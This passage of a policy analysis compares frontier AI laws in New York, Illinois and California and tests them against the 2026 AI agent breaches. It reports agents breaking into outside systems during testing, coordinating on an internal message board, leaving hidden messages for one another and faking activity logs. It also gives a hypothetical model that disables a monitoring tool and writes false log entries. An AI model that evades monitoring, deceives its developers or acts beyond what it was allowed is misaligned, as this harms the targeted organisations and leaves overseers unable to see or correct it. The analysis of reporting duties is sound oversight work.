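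A new research centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, will help DIGIT review safety frameworks and will independently evaluate advanced AI systems, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. If the centre can't compel developers to hand over their models, it will depend on their voluntary cooperation, as the UK's AI Security Institute does.

### How close this comes to registering models

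Suppose that Marlow, the invented company, has annual revenue of $800 million and registers with DIGIT as it starts training Heron's successor. Its disclosure statement identifies the company, much as an annual statement will in Illinois. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* lists corporate identity, ownership, contacts and fees for the Illinois version. An official learns from a form like this that Marlow exists and considers itself covered, but learns nothing about its models. Marlow also doesn't have to renew the statement when it trains or releases a new model. The registry that McKernon and colleagues proposed would instead have an entry for each model or family of models.

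New York fills part of this gap with its versions of two Californian duties, the transparency report on each new or substantially modified model and the quarterly summary of risks from internal use. An official could use these documents to list Marlow's models, perhaps including some it never releases. The list would probably not include the models' compute or training data, and it would omit Heron, which is below 10^26 FLOP.

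New York could come closer to a model registry without passing another law. According to MultiState, the Department of Financial Services can make rules under the act and may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements". A rule requiring registered companies to list their models and the compute used for each would create a basic model registry.

Companies decide for themselves whether the act covers them. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* advises them to write a memorandum recording their compute assumptions, their revenue and any exceptions they rely on. The state can take action against a company that fails to register, but a spokesperson declined to explain how. Officials should find unregistered companies more easily than under the city's hiring law, because few companies train models this large. Finding them will become harder if the number of models above 10^26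 FLOP reaches about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, as Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* projects.

### Incident reports within 72 hours

Frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to DIGIT within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has happened or learns facts that make it reasonable to believe one has. A developer therefore can't delay its report until its own investigation is finished.

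As in California, the company must alert an appropriate authority to an imminent risk of death or serious injury within 24 hours, but it must still send DIGIT the 72-hour report. Three days will often be too short to find out why a model misbehaved, so early reports may contain mistakes. The company can correct or add to its report later, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains.

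Members of the public can also report suspected incidents. DIGIT will publish an annual report that summarises the incident reports it receives, comments on the safety of frontier models and recommends changes to the act. Schwab and colleagues found that no authority in their twenty jurisdictions was responsible for combining companies' reports. DIGIT would be well placed to notice the same failure at several companies if they all report it.

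The attorney general can sue large developers for failing to submit required reports or for making false statements. EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*, a copy of the governor's announcement, gives maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, the higher penalty is 0.6 percent of revenue, well below the EU's 3 percent. Attorney General Letitia James announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November. Governor Hochul is considering whether to require emergency shutdown mechanisms, as California's expert advisers have proposed.

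### Illinois's annual audits

New York's bill originally required large developers to hire outside auditors, but lawmakers removed that provision. Illinois became the first state to enact an outside audit requirement when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits don't start until 1 January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

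The auditor checks whether a large developer complies with its own safety framework. The framework must cover catastrophic risk, safeguards, cybersecurity, internal governance, outside evaluations and the risks of internal use, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

Suppose Marlow promises in its framework to run new hacking tests after every major update, but the auditor finds test records for only three of its five major updates in 2028. An outsider could not have found this breach by reading Marlow's website. If Marlow had promised to test only before the first release, though, the auditor would have found no breach. A clean audit also would not show that the hacking tests were any good or that the remaining risk was acceptable.

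In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, Transparency Coalition expects AI auditors to act like financial accounting firms. The comparison is limited because accountants check a company's books against standards that other people wrote, while Marlow's auditor checks the company against a document that Marlow wrote. The comparison works better for factual questions, such as whether a test took place or who had access to a model's weights.

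Illinois requires developers to retain an independent third-party auditor every year, and the developer chooses the auditor (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The developer would normally pay the fee, and the law's critics assume that it will. California's expert advisers have suggested that the state might assign auditors instead, which would ease the pressure on auditors to please developers. California is setting up a register of auditors but does not require anyone to hire one, so each state has legislated for only part of an audit system.

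The rules on who receives the results are stronger. The full report goes to the Illinois attorney general and to the state's Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security (IEMA-OHS), while the public gets a redacted summary. A developer in Illinois can't keep a bad result from the state, unlike the New York City employers that declined to post their hiring audits.

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audits as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification. That is a fair account of what officials will learn about a company's conduct, but they will still rely mainly on the developer's own tests to judge the model.

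### The American Enterprise Institute's comparison

John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute compares the three laws in the institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (22 October 2026). He concludes that mandated transparency is the right starting point because prescriptive rules cannot keep up with changes in AI.

China's standard for chatbots illustrates the problem he has in mind, since it sets fixed pass marks and includes no tests of agents that use tools. Under the American laws, a developer that finds a better test can add it to its framework, which it must still publish and follow.

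Bailey's argument favours disclosure over detailed technical rules, but it does not justify omitting checks. An Illinois-style audit can keep pace with the technology because the auditor uses the developer's current framework. Jon Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, quoted in Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026), also treats transparency, testing and auditing as a foundation. He thinks the requirements are modest for the scale of the technology, since even the companies that build these systems seem unable to predict or control them reliably.

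### One incident reported to three states

Suppose Marlow released Heron's successor in October 2027 and still uses it to write code in-house. At 9 a.m. on Monday 6 March 2028, an engineer discovers that the model has been switching off a monitoring tool and writing false log entries to hide this. Nobody was testing the model for deception at the time. Marlow's safety team concludes that the behaviour shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, so the behaviour counts as a critical safety incident in all three states.

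If the engineer's discovery is enough to start the clock in each state, Marlow must send these reports:

| State | Recipient | Time allowed | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | DIGIT | 72 hours | 9 a.m., Thursday 9 March |
| Illinois | IEMA-OHS and the attorney general | 72 hours | 9 a.m., Thursday 9 March |
| California | Cal OES | 15 days | Tuesday 21 March |

If the model's actions had put lives at imminent risk, the shorter 24-hour deadline would have applied in all three states, and Marlow would have had to report the incident by 9 a.m. on Tuesday.

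Marlow therefore sends much the same account to four offices. Industry groups call the growing set of state laws a patchwork and complain about the cost of complying. Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups and small AI companies, called the Illinois audits an "expensive requirement" for startups with few or no lawyers. But only developers with revenue above $500 million need an audit, so the companies he described would be exempt.

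Filing duplicate reports also adds little work. Marlow's lawyers must check three statutes and use three filing systems, but the facts are the same and the definitions are similar. Marlow would probably send California its report on 9 March too, since a second version for the later deadline would take more work. Developers can reuse their other documents as well. On the day the Illinois House passed SB 315, OpenAI published a single governance framework designed to fit all three laws.

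The duplicate reports add little information. Once DIGIT has Marlow's account, the Illinois copy contains no new facts, though it does give them to an attorney general who can enforce that state's law. The main benefit is earlier notice, because New York's deadline is 12 days before California's. One state with a 72-hour deadline would provide the same early notice if it shared its reports with the others. New York and California may share reports with other government bodies, but they don't have to.

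At the next audit, an auditor could check whether Marlow followed the incident procedure in its framework, for example whether it restricted the model until it had repaired the monitoring tool. Illinois would receive the full findings, while New York and California would have only Marlow's own account unless they investigated or Illinois shared the report. The audit is probably the most expensive difference between the three laws. Kudon's coalition objected to it partly because it departs from the common standard that companies want, but a uniform standard without audits would have removed the main new source of evidence.

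The complaint is stronger outside frontier AI. Keith reports that at the December debate on federal pre-emption, Matt Schruers cited online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the data they could use to do it. A company may struggle to obey both requirements. The frontier laws don't conflict in this way, because a report that meets the 72-hour deadline also meets the 15-day one.

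New state laws could still conflict if their definitions or thresholds differ. CSIS lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts alongside the three enacted laws and sees signs of a consensus on requiring safety frameworks. Illinois has limited conflicts within the state by reserving AI regulation to the state government, which probably prevents Chicago from passing its own version of New York City's hiring law.

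## What officials learned from the AI agent breaches of 2026

During 2026, AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta entered other organisations' computer systems during testing or training by their developers. Officials would expect to hear about such breaches, so they show how the reporting duties work in practice. New York's and Illinois's laws had not yet taken effect and the federal reporting duty no longer existed, so the duties most likely to apply were those in California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act.

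### Six sets of breaches

In May, OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, for the San Francisco news site Mission Local, that the public learned of this only on 4 September, when Reuters linked OpenAI to it. In June, an AI agent gained access to the portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

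OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. They took 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July, according to the California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for a hearing on 10 August. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible, according to OpenAI's technical report and Fortune. OpenAI told the public the next day.

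Anthropic then searched about 141,000 of its own test logs and found three cases in which its models had entered real organisations' systems. Its representative described the search at the August hearing, transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). Anadolu Agency reported that the tests dated back to April. Meta also disclosed a breach that summer, and Google confirmed one in September after press reports.

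| Breach | When it happened | When the developer knew | Who disclosed it first | When officials heard, at the latest | Duty that might have applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German website (OpenAI) | May | Unclear | Reuters, to the public | 4 September | EU incident reporting, SB 53 |
| Australian Medicare portal | June | August | The developer, to the Australian government | 10 September | SB 53 |
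| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 9 to 13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face, to the public | 16 July | EU incident reporting, SB 53 |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | Between 21 and 30 July | Anthropic, to the organisations and the public | 30 July | EU incident reporting, SB 53 |
| Meta | Unclear | Unclear | Meta, to the public | 10 August | EU incident reporting, SB 53 |
| Google | Unclear | Unclear | The press | September | EU incident reporting, SB 53 |

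Some officials may have heard earlier in private. The longest known delay between a developer learning of a breach and telling a government was 10 to 40 days, for the Medicare portal breach.

In the Hugging Face case, officials would have learned nothing new from a reporting duty that began when the attack was discovered. A 15-day deadline counted from 20 July would have fallen on 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI's public statement. Even New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 23 July, two days after the statement.

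An earlier report could have made a difference. OpenAI has acknowledged detecting irregular activity among its agents in May. If SB 53 had required OpenAI to report that activity, officials would have heard about it by 15 June, more than three weeks before the attack.

### Whether California's law required a report

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told the August hearing that OpenAI's breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Mission Local reported that SB 53 did not cover the German, Anthropic or Meta incidents either.

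The public accounts of these breaches mention no deaths, injuries or stolen model weights, and nothing close to the act's definition of a catastrophe. So the breaches don't seem to fit any of the three kinds of critical safety incident that require harm. California says OpenAI admitted to more than 80 losses of control, but those would not fit either unless they hurt someone.

Suppose Heron's successor breaks into a hospital's booking system during a test at Marlow, looks around and leaves. Marlow has no duty to report that to the state as a loss of control. If the model also deletes an appointment and a patient is harmed as a result, Marlow must report within 15 days, even though the security failure is the same.

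The fourth kind of incident, in which a model deceives its developer, doesn't require harm. Several summaries of the act leave it out, including the Assembly's background paper and CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The National Law Review summary includes it. This kind of incident fits the Hugging Face attack better than the other three do.

The evaluator METR found that OpenAI's agents left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking logs looks like deceiving a developer to get around its monitoring. The act excludes deception in a test designed to provoke it, but OpenAI was testing hacking skills, so that exclusion probably doesn't apply. Mission Local overstates the exclusion when it describes the duty as limited to incidents outside an evaluation.

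The deception must also show a materially greater catastrophic risk, and OpenAI would have its best defence on this point. Its representative told the hearing that the company had reduced the models' safeguards for the test and that these conditions did not represent normal use. But agents that attack a company unprompted and hide their activity are close to what the act was written to guard against. The act would also apply only if training the model took more than 10^26 FLOP. A report was arguably due, but the case isn't clear enough to say that OpenAI broke the law.

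Snow did not explain which part of the definition OpenAI's breach failed to meet. He was answering Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who had mentioned 50 deaths or injuries and $1 billion in damage. METR did not publish its findings about the logs until 26 August. In September, Cal OES told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That limit is reasonable, but it doesn't address the deception.

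The argument for a report is weaker in Anthropic's case. Its representative said that an outside evaluator had left the internet connection open by mistake, and that the models believed they were still in the exercise. That account suggests confusion more than deception. She also said that one of the models was not a frontier model, so SB 53 would not cover it whatever it did. For the other breaches, the argument for a report depends mainly on whether the agents hid their actions from their developers.

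### Whether California received any reports

There is no public record of a report to California about any of these breaches. Bauer-Kahan asked Snow whether the state's portal had received any reports. He replied that his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic and that OpenAI's breach did not meet the threshold, but he did not say whether the portal had received any.

Outsiders can't request the confidential reports, but Cal OES could probably disclose how many it has received. Without a number, outsiders can't tell whether it has received any. Snow said that after the breaches his office briefed developers on their duties under SB 53, which had then been in force for seven months.

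OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the act. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the proposal would require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. The requirement would cover tests like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack. But the wording might not cover the hijacking of a website that holds nothing confidential, and the state would learn nothing from monitoring alone.

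California's expert advisers want to widen the definition of a reportable event and shorten the reporting deadline to 48 hours. The wider definition matters more, because a deadline has no effect on events that companies don't have to report. New York and Illinois have largely copied California's current definition, so their faster deadlines would not solve this problem either.

### Whether the EU's AI Act covers a model under test

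The EU's AI Office has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the breaches, but whether the AI Act applies to them is still disputed. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Zhang (2026) argues in *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野*, a Chinese legal commentary, that this exclusion and the definition of a provider together make the duties to document, test and report on a model depend on its release. One of the models that attacked Hugging Face was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

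Experts therefore think the Act does not cover these breaches, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*. But the article also cites a Commission official who disagreed, telling Euronews that the Act can apply if a model breaks out of its test environment and this affects the EU market.

The research exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. A test that accidentally reaches another company's servers has real-world effects, but its designers meant it to stay in the laboratory, so lawyers could reasonably argue either way about whether the exemption applies.

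The official's view is easier to defend for some breaches than for others. The Assembly's paper quotes a Politico article that describes one of the two models in the Hugging Face attack as publicly released. If OpenAI offered that model in Europe, an exemption for models not yet on the market would be hard to apply to it. The German website is the clearest case of an effect inside the EU. Anthropic's cases fit the official's view less well, because its models used a connection that someone had left open rather than breaking out.

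A practical objection to starting providers' duties only when a model escapes is that they need to document the model and assess its risks in advance. The duty to notify the Commission about large models does start before release, but it probably covers only models the company plans to sell, not prototypes kept for research.

The Hugging Face attack also took place a few weeks before the Commission's enforcement powers began, which limited what officials could do. The Commission's requests for information may still be useful, because officials can learn what happened without first settling whether the companies had to report it.

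### What the hearings and investigations added

At the August hearing, California legislators mostly heard the companies' own accounts. The background paper relied on posts by OpenAI and Anthropic and on a Politico article, so members began with roughly what was already public. The paper also placed OpenAI's test in late July, although the attack it described ended on 13 July.

Anthropic's representative said the three organisations had names very similar to those of the fictional targets in the test instructions, which helps explain how a model could mistake a real company for part of the exercise. Bauer-Kahan told Snow that OpenAI's promised voluntary report would probably be more helpful than anything the state would receive under SB 53.

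OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, access to investigate the Hugging Face attack. They found that about 1,200 agents had discovered an internal message board and that 700 had joined the attack. But OpenAI limited their inquiry to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although the irregular activity dated back to May. The two organisations also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how effectively the company had investigated. OpenAI's representative had said at the hearing that the company did not want to mark its own homework, but the outside review could provide independent findings only about the agents' behaviour, not about the company's own failures.

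Scott Wiener believes his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. He may be right, since the bill required outside audits and a way to shut models down. But an annual audit could easily have been done before May and found nothing unusual. In early September, Wiener and the legislators who wrote the New York and Illinois laws called on companies to negotiate a pact on the pace of development, because they expected the technology to move faster than governments, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

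Officials learned more when they could compel answers. California's Department of Justice subpoenaed OpenAI, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. The figure of more than 80 losses of control came from the attorney general's investigation. Mission Local reports that members of Congress demanded key records from OpenAI "to little avail".

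### Whether any duty brought the news first

As far as is known, officials did not first learn of any of the six cases in the table through a registry, a government evaluation or a disclosure duty. Snow told the hearing that the incidents then known had come to light through voluntary public disclosure, not a reporting obligation. The evidence in these cases came from companies, outside researchers, journalists and the attorney general's investigation, although Singer and colleagues value SB 53 as a source of evidence.

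The UK's AI Security Institute was the first to know about the out-of-scope actions in its own July tests, but that accident happened in a government laboratory and gave no warning about what companies were doing in theirs.

SB 53's quarterly summaries of risk from internal use could have warned California before the Hugging Face attack. On the default three-month schedule, a summary would have been due around the end of June, after OpenAI noticed the irregular activity and just over a week before the attack began. If OpenAI assessed the activity and kept to that schedule, Cal OES may have received a warning. Snow told the hearing only that his office "can receive" such summaries.
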